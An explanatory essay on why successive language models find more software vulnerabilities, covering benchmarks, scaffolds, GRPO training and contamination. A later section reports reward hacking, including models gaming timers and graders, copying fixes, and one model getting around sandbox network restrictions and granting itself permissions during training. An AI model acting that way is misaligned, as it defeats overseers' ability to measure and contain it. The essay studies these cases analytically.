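# Why newer language models find more software vulnerabilities

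## What vulnerability finding is and what changes between model generations

Vulnerability finding is the search for mistakes in software that let someone break its security rules, for instance by reading or changing data they should not have access to. Security researchers do it by reading code and running automatic tools. In the last few years they have also begun using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each recent generation of these models has found more vulnerabilities than the one before. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity.

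It is fairly clear that newer models do better at finding vulnerabilities, but it is harder to say why. This is partly because a new model differs from the old one in many ways at once, and partly because people use "finding vulnerabilities" to mean several different tasks.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities, proofs of concept and exploits

For example, a chat server might let each user set a nickname. The user's program sends the nickname's length, then the nickname itself, and the server copies that many characters into a slot of memory with room for 32. If the programmer forgot to check that the length is 32 or less, a longer nickname runs past the end of the slot and overwrites whatever is stored next to it.

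The missing check is a vulnerability as well as a bug because a stranger can use it to change data that belongs to the server. If the server showed nicknames in the wrong colour, that would be only a bug. Bugs that are not vulnerabilities are more common. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool cURL, estimated in spring 2026 that about one in ten of the reports he received described a vulnerability and that most of the others described real bugs, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes*.

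A message with a 40-character nickname that crashes the server is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and that outside input can reach it. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as administrator rights. CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reporting, uses the term more broadly, for any software that uses a vulnerability to some effect, even if it only demonstrates that the flaw exists. The narrower sense is more useful for measuring models because a proof of concept doesn't show whether an attacker could do any harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The crash may be enough harm by itself, though, because the definition of a vulnerability in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, which governs the US National Vulnerability Database, includes damage to a system's availability, and a stranger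 who can crash the chat server at will can make it unavailable.

If the server's maintainers do not know about the missing check when somebody finds it, the flaw is a zero-day.

### Finding, reproducing, exploiting and patching

These are separate skills because each starts from different information. A model that has to find a flaw gets only the code. Reproducing a known flaw is easier because the model starts with more information. In *SEC-bench* (2025), a test built from real vulnerabilities, the model gets a description of the flaw and an error report, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. For patching, it also gets a working proof of concept and must write a repair.

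Patching a known vulnerability can be much easier than finding, triggering and patching one unaided. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the proof of concept and the crash log for hundreds of old vulnerabilities, and it produced an acceptable patch for 82.3% of them. When it had to find, trigger and repair a flaw without this help, its success rate was 19.2%. A spending limit cut short more than half of these runs, which explains some of the drop but far from all of it. The pattern is similar for smart contracts, the programs that manage funds on a blockchain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on patching them when told which mechanism was broken. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites this result as a reason to leave patching out of its own tests.

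Exploiting a flaw presents different difficulties from finding one. Ben Asher's team gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws it had found and ran several hundred attempts at turning them into attacks. Two worked, and only in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. On a different test, which mostly measures the ability to make programs crash, Opus 4.6 produced roughly 250 or 275 lower-grade crashes and Mythos Preview produced 595. The improvement between the two models therefore looks much larger when measured by working exploits than by crashes, which roughly doubled.

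There is also no fixed order of difficulty. *BountyBench* (May 2025) found agents strong at exploiting and patching flaws in real systems, but weak at detecting new ones. This contrasts with Firefox, probably because *BountyBench*'s tasks covered common classes of web security risk, while a browser has many more defences between a flaw and any gain from it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the compiled program before and after a fix, but not the source code. Its results matched the Firefox pattern, with the best agent triggering the flaw in 88% of tasks and exploiting it in 20%.

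The figures that make patching look like the easiest task depend on what counts as a patch. A repair has to remove the flaw and leave the program working. Making the chat server reject every nickname would stop the crash, but the server would no longer work properly. Rejecting only nicknames of exactly 40 characters would also stop the crash, but leave the flaw in place. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's patching tasks, but warns that a patch that passes a single proof of concept may only hide that one crash.

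### How a model searches a codebase

A language model only produces text, so to search software it needs a scaffold, a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. The model and scaffold together are usually called an agent. The scaffold that Anthropic's researchers used for Mythos Preview is simple. They put the target program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program doesn't limit the length of a nickname. It then runs the program to test this. If nothing happens, it may attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows the contents of its memory, and then revise the input or drop the hypothesis. At the end, it either provides a report and a proof of concept or states that it found no bug.

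Before this loop starts, the model grades each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies then start on the most promising files, one file each, so that they do not all return the same flaw. A final copy reads the reports and filters out trivial ones.

Hypotheses about where a bug lies can come from a project's history as well as its code. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Opus 4.6 searched for vulnerabilities in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The model tried feeding the program generated inputs and reading its code, but found nothing significant. It then read the project's history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function and might still lack the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.

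### What fuzzers miss and what sanitizers confirm

Fuzzing requires no understanding of the code. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Better fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them. A fuzzer would find the chat server's missing check almost at once, because nearly any long nickname would trigger a crash. Shi and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

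The bugs that remain in heavily fuzzed software are mostly those that random variation rarely triggers. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing and code review. It appeared only when two distant pieces of networking code ran at the same moment in an unlucky order, and until that happened a fuzzer had no sign that it was getting closer. An agent using Opus 4.6 found the flaw by working out which functions belonged together and steering a fuzzer towards them. The agent then spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's defences, and completed the exploit only after a human expert saw a way to use an unrelated part of the kernel.

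Confirming a memory error is much easier than finding one. The chat server may keep running normally after receiving a nickname that is one character too long, but a sanitizer reveals the error. The best-known sanitizer, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, adds checks when a developer compiles a test version of the program. It reports an error when the program touches memory outside a slot or memory that it has already released. The program typically runs at half speed with these checks, which hardly matters in a test. Mythos Preview's testers write that all 112 bugs they sent to Mozilla from the Opus 4.6 work were real. However, only 22 of the findings were vulnerabilities, and deciding which ones still took human judgement.

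Logic flaws have no such check. Suppose the chat server let any user change any other user's nickname. The program would run as written, without a memory error or a crash, and only someone who knew the intended rule could spot the mistake. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also finds logic flaws, including ways to bypass login pages, but concede that their near-perfect method of validating memory errors doesn't work for these. Most of the large tests and much of the published work therefore concern memory errors in C and C++ programs, so the evidence that models have improved is mainly about those errors.

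### One attempt and many

A search of this kind usually takes more than one run. The most serious vulnerability that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, came from about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

Test results therefore depend on how many attempts the testers allow. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

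pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each attempt, p, is 5%, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts (pass@20) is 64%. If a newer model doubles p to 10%, pass@20 rises to 88%. The same improvement doubles the single-attempt score but raises pass@20 by little more than a third.

The 64% figure assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a model always solves the same 5 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 95. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@20 is also 5%. Real models lie somewhere between these two cases. Shi and colleagues observed that the great majority of tasks that failed once failed again on a plain retry, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. Putting a model's average success rate into the formula will therefore usually overestimate the benefit of extra attempts.

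### How developers train a model

Training has two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and code, which can include discussions of bugs and write-ups of old vulnerabilities. Post-training is all later training. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. When an automatic check determines the reward, for instance by running a program's tests, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Security training is training on tasks that the developer chose to improve the model's security skill, and a sanitizer could provide the automatic check.

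### What may differ between two releases

A new model may be larger than its predecessor or may have been pre-trained on more or better code. Its post-training may also have changed, through longer reinforcement learning on ordinary programming or security training. Anthropic's researchers say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities and that these abilities came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could get a much better vulnerability finder without intending to build one.

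Other differences come from how people use the model, including the scaffold and the inference compute, which is the computation spent on longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds under the same limits on time and money, and it completed 10.6% of the full find-and-fix tasks in one and 5.4% in the other. Much of the gap came from how the scaffolds read files. The weaker one loaded whole files and used up its budget sooner, while the other searched for the relevant lines.

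A model that refuses a task scores zero, even if it has the skill to solve it. Developers train models to refuse some security requests and use safeguards outside the model to block others. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it warned that its new safeguards would interfere with some legitimate research. Wijayadi and colleagues avoided this problem by running their main tests under special access programmes with the safeguards off, so their figures do not describe what an ordinary customer would get.

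Finally, the test itself may change, or may measure something other than skill. Code repositories often include their change history, so an agent that can read later entries can look up the official fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) examined five tests of agents for nine such problems, including leftover history and open network access, and found none that dealt with all nine. Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in the training data, can also raise scores without any gain in skill, and newer models have usually had more chance to learn the answers to old tests. Shi and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 did equally well on both. GPT-5.2 scored 21.7% on the older flaws and 13.0% on the newer ones, a gap that could be chance but doesn't rule out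 contamination. Zero-days avoid this problem because nobody had published the answers. Tests can also become too easy. By late 2025, Opus 4.5 had nearly solved Anthropic's test on known vulnerabilities, so the company built a harder one, and scores on the two are not comparable.

A rise in score from one release to the next reflects all these changes, some of which probably reinforce one another. In Shi and colleagues' tests, with a limit of $10 per task, Opus 4.5 completed 19.2% of the full tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of a somewhat larger set. But removing the spending limit raised Opus 4.5's score to 34.1% without any new training. Developers rarely release two models that differ in only one respect, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from each change.

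## How different kinds of training could improve vulnerability finding

To find a vulnerability, a model has to choose where to look, guess what might be wrong, build an input that reaches the suspected mistake, and interpret what happens. Different kinds of training give practice at different parts of this work, so if a developer changed only one kind between two releases, some scores should rise more than others.

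### Pre-training on code, patches and vulnerability records

In pre-training, the model reads the beginning of a text and adjusts its parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. A token is a word or part of a word. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

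P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and training raises this product for the texts in the collection. The formula does not depend on whether code works or is secure.

The model can still learn about security this way because public repositories record repairs as well as code. If someone fixed the chat server from the earlier example, the patch would add a line that compares the nickname's length with 32, and the accompanying message might mention an overflow. A model will predict that line better if it has learned that copying outside data into a fixed-size slot needs a length check. Public vulnerability records also list the type of flaw and often the affected function. This material is easy to collect. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) notes that researchers typically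 build vulnerability datasets from security-related changes on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

Pre-training should mainly help the model guess what might be wrong. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes an old attack on Rails, a web framework, that combined three obscure facts about how Rails handled input. The essay argues that a model trained on the world's open-source web frameworks already knows all three. That is plausible, but an attacker also had to see that the facts could be combined, which knowing each one doesn't guarantee.

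A model that has learned when code needs a length check can apply that knowledge to a new program, but memorising the fix for one old flaw won't help it there. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier points out that language models perform best on inputs that resemble their training data, such as widely used open-source projects. He also mentions research in which models that detected nearly every real bug also reported flaws in code that had already been patched. A model might do this if it recognised what a vulnerable function generally looks like but didn't check for the patch.

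Training on code may also help with reasoning more generally. In a controlled comparison in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a small model trained on code before mathematics solved 21.9% of a set of school maths problems, while a copy trained on general text first solved 19.1%. The gain is modest and may not carry over to security.

During pre-training, the model never runs a program, so it gets no practice at finding out that a guess was wrong. Reinforcement learning adds that practice. Pre-training also teaches the model to predict code as people wrote it, including mistakes that nobody has noticed.

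### How group-relative reinforcement learning works

Several of the training runs with published details use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* introduced it for mathematics, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train reasoning at large scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of Xiaomi models, applied it to a mix of tasks that includes security.

The method works as follows:

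1. The model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in this group.
4. It gives each attempt an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of the group.
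5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.
6. The updated model attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

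Suppose the task is to crash the chat server, a sanitizer checks the result, and 2 of 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If both successful attempts looked up the size of the memory slot before choosing a nickname, without being told to, the model becomes more likely to do that next time.

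The original version of GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy. GRPO's main advantage over the older method, PPO, is that it needs less memory and computation. PPO trains a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward.

Some later versions subtract the mean but skip the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. The division matters most when success is rare. If only 1 of 8 attempts succeeds, that attempt's advantage is +2.65 with the division and +0.88 without it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) explains that, with the division, a correct attempt's advantage grows as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate, so it becomes very large as p approaches zero.

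### Why hard security tasks teach little at first

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the rewards, even if one attempt nearly crashed the server and another failed to start it. The advantages are also all 0 if all 8 attempts succeed.

A task is therefore useful only if its group contains both successes and failures. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of this as

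1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is again the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts per task, the number in *MiMo-V2.6*, a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing a mixed group. If the success rate is 1%, the chance is 15%, and if it is 10%, the chance is 81%.

A model learns little from security tasks until it can solve some of them occasionally, and general coding skill is an obvious source of these early successes. A model that improves from one success in a thousand to one in a hundred would still fail nearly every task if given one attempt at each, but it could learn from the same security tasks roughly nine times as often. This would make it hard to separate the contributions of general training and security training to a later gain, because each would have made the other more effective.

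Developers often remove the useless groups. The method in *DAPO* (2025) discards tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and draws others until the batch is full. Xiaomi's researchers filter their groups in a similar way. This saves computation, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it biases training towards tasks of middling difficulty. A developer could include thousands of hard security tasks in training, and the model might learn from very few of them. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. The correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal matters, since a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

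Besides relying on general skill, developers can get the first successes by giving partial credit. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to propose strategies for reproducing vulnerabilities and rewards it for reaching intermediate milestones. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the beginning of a known solution to a hard problem and has it complete the rest. Developers can also fine-tune a model on worked examples before starting reinforcement learning. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 60,000 solutions from a stronger model, because the small model it trained knew little of Triton, a language for programming graphics chips.

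Developers can also start with easier security tasks. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) recommends moving from toy programs to capture-the-flag challenges, then to ordinary open-source software and finally to heavily defended targets. Brumley compares this to the path of a student who came to security from maths competitions, practised on progressively harder exercises and won Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, two years later. A weaker general model could therefore still learn from security training, but the developer would have to do more to prepare the tasks.

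### Programming tasks checked by tests

Programming tasks are a natural source of general skill because a computer can easily check the answers. They made up 68% of the reinforcement learning tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, and security tasks made up 4%, or roughly 1,070 and 60 of the 1,568 tasks in each batch.

Xiaomi's researchers built many of the programming tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They restored the project to its state before the change and gave the model a description of what to do. After the model edited the code, some tests checked that the new behaviour worked and others checked that nothing else had broken. The researchers ran the tests eight times to find any that gave inconsistent results, and had an agent compare four attempts at each task to find tests that accepted wrong solutions or rejected correct ones.

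To earn the reward, the model has to find the relevant function in an unfamiliar project, follow a value from one file to another, run the program and interpret its errors. It would need all of these abilities to search for vulnerabilities. They aren't specific to one type of flaw, so this training should help it find logic flaws, such as a missing permission check, as well as memory errors.

But tests check only a sample of possible inputs. If the tests for the chat server use the nicknames "Alice" and "Bob", the server will pass whether or not it checks their length. A model can therefore earn the full reward while making the mistake that a vulnerability researcher looks for.

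*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a program verifier, which tries to prove that the code meets a formal specification for every possible input. The verifier breaks the proof into many smaller obligations, including one that the program never reads or writes outside an array. The missing length check would leave that obligation unproved even if nobody had thought to test a long nickname. The model gets partial credit for the share of obligations it proves, so its failed attempts can still receive different rewards.

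This kind of training should encourage a model to think about unusual inputs, which is a large part of finding vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues measured whether the models wrote provably correct code and resolved issues in real projects, but not whether they got better at considering unusual inputs. The method also needs a formal specification, which most software lacks.

### Debugging and repair

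Many programming tasks give the model a broken program and a description of the problem, such as an error message, and the model has to find the cause. The reward usually depends on tests. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes an alternative called SWE-RL, which uses simple rules to compare the model's repair with the one the project's developers made. This avoids running the program, but a correct repair that looks different would presumably get a lower reward.

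Debugging gives a model practice at forming a hypothesis, testing it and dropping it if it is wrong. To explain why a 40-character nickname crashes a chat server, the model has to identify the same missing length check it would look for when searching for vulnerabilities. Training on bug repair should therefore also help a model find vulnerabilities, though it should help most with patching them.

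The main difference between debugging and searching for vulnerabilities is that in a debugging task, the model is told that something is wrong, and usually what. Someone searching for vulnerabilities has no such hint, and most of the functions they read will be fine. If every training task contains a bug, the model is never rewarded for concluding that there isn't one. This could be another reason models report flaws in code that has already been patched.

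Training models directly to judge code, including safe code, might help. *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) applies GRPO to a model's reasoning about whether software is vulnerable. However, if the answer is only yes or no, a model that guesses will be right about half the time on a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples. When a guess is right, training reinforces the whole attempt, including any faulty reasoning that came before the guess.

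### Security tasks checked by a crash or a flag

An input that crashes a program in a particular way is hard to guess, as is the hidden string in a capture-the-flag exercise. This makes it useful to reward a model for finding either one. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), for example, uses capture-the-flag exercises for training.

In the security tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, the model has to reproduce known vulnerabilities. It gets the source code, a compiled program it can run, the type of flaw and the name of the function where the crash must happen. It then has to produce an input that causes the crash. A sanitizer reports the crash's type and location, and the model earns the reward only if both match the original report.

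The match is necessary because large C and C++ projects can contain dozens of crashes that an input can reach. Xiaomi's researchers rejected two other checks. The first, used in a test called CyberGym, accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. This rejects correct inputs if the patch was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also affect the result. The second uses a language model to judge the input, but they found that its verdict on the same input varied between runs. Comparing two entries in a sanitizer report takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer.

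OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases for such tasks, far more than exist for other security skills. But these are mostly memory errors and similar faults, so a model could get a lot of practice with them and very little with logic flaws.

This training also gives the model less practice at locating vulnerabilities than at triggering them if hints reveal which function contains the flaw. Brumley objects to such hints for this reason, but he doesn't think rewarding any crash would solve the problem. A model could then earn the reward repeatedly by finding the easiest bug in each program.

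He proposes asking the model to find all the vulnerabilities in a program without telling it how many there are, or whether there are any. The model can submit any number of inputs. The grader runs them and uses the list of functions that were active at each crash to group inputs that trigger the same bug. Suppose the model submits four inputs for the chat server. Two trigger the missing length check, one triggers a different bug and one does nothing. The grader counts two discoveries and lowers the score for the useless input. If the people who built the task didn't know about the second bug, they add it to the list of known vulnerabilities.

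New bugs of this kind are common even in carefully prepared programs. Brumley's team won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and he reports that half of the contest's hand-made programs contained vulnerabilities that the organisers didn't know about. A grader that accepts only one correct answer would give a model no credit for finding them.

To train a model to write exploits, the developer has to reward more than a crash. The developer might check whether the model can read memory it shouldn't have access to, or start a program the target should never run. Brumley's ExploitBench divides the path from triggering a flaw to full control into 16 steps. He designed it as a test, but rewarding each step in training would give a model partial credit for an unfinished exploit.

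Developers already have access to many security tasks. Brumley, an executive at the security company Bugcrowd, reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. He benefits if these environments are considered important, but he doesn't credit them with all of the models' progress in security. If such training explains much of the improvement, security scores should have risen faster than coding scores, especially on memory errors and other flaws that a program can check.

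### Long tasks with tools

A search of a real codebase can involve hundreds of actions, and training on short questions gives a model no practice at keeping track of them. In the training run described in *MiMo-V2.6*, attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Even with attempts this long, the reward comes from a check at the end.

This should help a model remember which hypotheses it has ruled out, recover from failed commands and avoid wasting its budget. With enough practice, a model might also learn to search files for the relevant lines instead of loading them whole, even when the scaffold doesn't force it to.

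Long attempts make it harder to tell which steps to reward. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, GRPO with a single reward at the end gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model spends 90,000 tokens on a wrong hypothesis and then finds the flaw, training strengthens the wrong hypothesis as well as the discovery. If it has a good hypothesis but makes a mistake in the last command, training weakens the good hypothesis along with the mistake. This should partly even out over many attempts, because useless steps also appear in failures, but the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

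Developers can make the reward more precise. Woo and colleagues reward the plan and the code separately, so that an error in the code discourages a good plan less. Xiaomi's researchers withhold credit from badly formed tool calls even when the attempt succeeds. They also vary the scaffold during training, since a model that always works in the same one may learn habits that are useless elsewhere. Their model's coding scores rose in the four scaffolds used in training and in three others.

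If training on long tasks is important, models should improve most on complete searches, where they have to find, trigger and repair a flaw by themselves, and less on questions about a single function. Newer models should also benefit more from a larger budget than older ones do.

### Could cheating in training teach security skills?

Models sometimes earn a reward without doing the task by exploiting a flaw in the check or the surrounding environment, which researchers call reward hacking. GRPO can reinforce it strongly. For example, if seven of eight attempts at a hard task fail, and in the eighth the model finds the file with the expected answers and copies them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if nobody notices.

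Some writers have suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became good at security because it had practised looking for broken assumptions many times before anyone asked it to find a vulnerability. *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by a machine-learning researcher who writes as uberdavid, gives examples from Anthropic's documentation. When the model had to make a program faster, it moved the work into a function that the timer didn't measure. When it had to make forecasts, it trained its forecasting program on the data that the grader would use. In both cases it worked out what the designers had taken for granted and found a way around it, much as a vulnerability researcher would. This explanation is, in uberdavid's words, informed speculation.

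The post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes* tries to estimate how much practice the model got at circumventing restrictions during training. Anthropic reported that the model got around network restrictions to download helpful data in about 0.01% of training episodes. The author guesses that there were on the order of 100 million episodes, which would mean about 10,000 of this kind, plus perhaps 100,000 in which the model gave itself extra permissions. The author is about 70% confident in the explanation suggested by the title and predicts that the model would be noticeably worse at security without this experience.

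It isn't clear how much the model could have learned from these attempts. If it repeated one trick ten thousand times, it would learn only that trick. The author accepts that the model may have found few distinct ways around the network restrictions, but expects more variety in how it gained permissions, because developers tend to block a method once they discover it.

Many known cases of cheating are also quite simple. When Xiaomi's models cheated on repair tasks, they typically downloaded a newer version of the project and copied the fix, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. Woo and colleagues describe models that were supposed to write their own code for a graphics chip but called an existing library. Neither trick requires understanding how a program handles memory.

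Cheating might also make a model more willing to look for flaws without making it any better at finding them. Several commenters on the post raised this objection. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers some support for it. Fine-tuning models on examples of cheating generally made them more reliable at tricks they could already find when asked. There were exceptions, including one trick that two of the models could find only after fine-tuning. The experiment used small coding exploits and worked examples, so it doesn't settle what long reinforcement learning would do.

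There is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes cheating more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much more cheating in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive reinforcement learning, than in the closely related DeepSeek-V3. This does not show whether cheating improves security skills. Ordinary programming practice could also explain those skills, and the post's author considers this the most likely alternative.

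A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one in environments with many different flaws in the checks and the other in environments without them. The researchers would then give both copies the same explicit instruction to look for vulnerabilities in unfamiliar programs, which would reduce the effect of any difference in their willingness to look. If the first copy still found more vulnerabilities, the conjecture would look much stronger.

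*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar pair of environments to study whether cheating leads to other bad behaviour. One has 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can beat by quitting before the tests run or by writing in the expected answers. The other closes these loopholes and serves as a control. Researchers testing the conjecture about security would need less obvious flaws. They would also need tasks that an honest model can sometimes solve, because an honest copy that failed every attempt would learn nothing, and the comparison would show only that some training is better than none.

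### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations could be true of the same model. They predict different patterns in the scores, but other things can produce the same patterns. For example, a model that already repairs almost every flaw in a test has little room to improve at repair. If general training in code then raises its score for finding flaws, the rise could look like the effect of security training. Equal scores on old and new flaws would be evidence against memorised answers, but not against general patterns learned in pre-training.

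| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General training in code | Finding and repair improve together, across many types of flaw | Security scores rise while coding scores stay the same |
| Security training | Security scores rise more than coding scores, most of all where a program can check the answer | Gains are just as large for flaws that need human judgement |
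| Training on long tasks with tools | Complete searches improve most, and newer models benefit more from large budgets | Gains are just as large on short questions about one function |
| Memorised vulnerabilities | Gains are smaller on flaws disclosed after the training data ended | Gains are equal on older and newer flaws of similar difficulty |
| Rewarded cheating (conjecture) | A model trained with flawed checks finds more vulnerabilities than a copy trained with sound ones | The two copies do equally well when told to look for vulnerabilities |

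## What benchmark scores show across model generations

Some of these predictions concern the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so it matters how much information about the flaw the model gets in each test. For the chat server's missing length check, the model would get the server's code and a sentence about the missing check in CyberGym. In ExploitBench it would also get the patch that added the check, and in ExploitGym it would get a 40-character nickname that crashes the server. In all three tests, someone else has already found the flaw, so a high score is only weak evidence that the model could have found it.

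### CyberGym and known flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, the agent gets the code from before the repair, a working copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, that gives its type and rough location. The description saves a lot of searching, because a typical project in the set has over 1,000 files and nearly 390,000 lines of code. The agent must then write an input that triggers the flaw, and it succeeds if the input sets off a sanitizer in the old version but not in the repaired one.

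Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the main 2025 comparison, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, reported that it scored 83% with one attempt per task. The card also listed scores of 67% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%.

The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance, but the test set-up changed along with the models. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran the models in one public scaffold, allowed 100 steps per task and mostly turned extended reasoning off or down to save money. Anthropic gave its models a tool for reasoning between steps. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are easier to compare because the same company tested both, but the gap between their scores is much smaller.

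CyberGym has a harder version that omits the description of the flaw, which comes closer to testing whether a model can find flaws. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of those tasks, compared with about 9% when it had the description. Anthropic's scores are for the easier version.

The 2025 results also included three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair ordinary software. They did well on SWE-bench, which tests code repair, but none scored above 2% on CyberGym. This suggests that training in code repair doesn't always teach a model to find vulnerabilities. But these models were fairly small and their training was narrow, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of broad training on a large model.

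### Tests that leave the finding to the model

CyberGym-E2E is a public benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from 920 flaws in 139 projects. The agent has to find, trigger and repair a flaw without being given a description of it.

Anthropic has an internal test that also starts from the code alone. Carlini and colleagues describe running each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data can get into a program, across about 1,000 open-source projects. The testers grade the worst crash in each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (the model can fully redirect what the program does next).

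Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 performed almost identically. Each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 in about 100 and grade 3 once, but neither achieved a complete takeover (grade 5). Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 combined, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5, all ten in fully patched software. The share of entry points where a model produced any crash rose from about 4% to almost 9%.

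Nobody knows how many of the 7,000 entry points lead to a bug, so 9% could be a large or a small share of those that do. Years of fuzzing will also have removed the bugs that are easy to find. The lower grades include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has published newer results from a test on the same collection of projects, but they are on a different scale. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the system card for Mythos 5 reports that this model triggered a crash 80% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview scored only 9% in the earlier results, and it is the same model, so Anthropic must have changed the targets, the number of attempts or the scoring. The newer figures can still be compared with each other, and they show Mythos 5 only slightly ahead of Mythos Preview.

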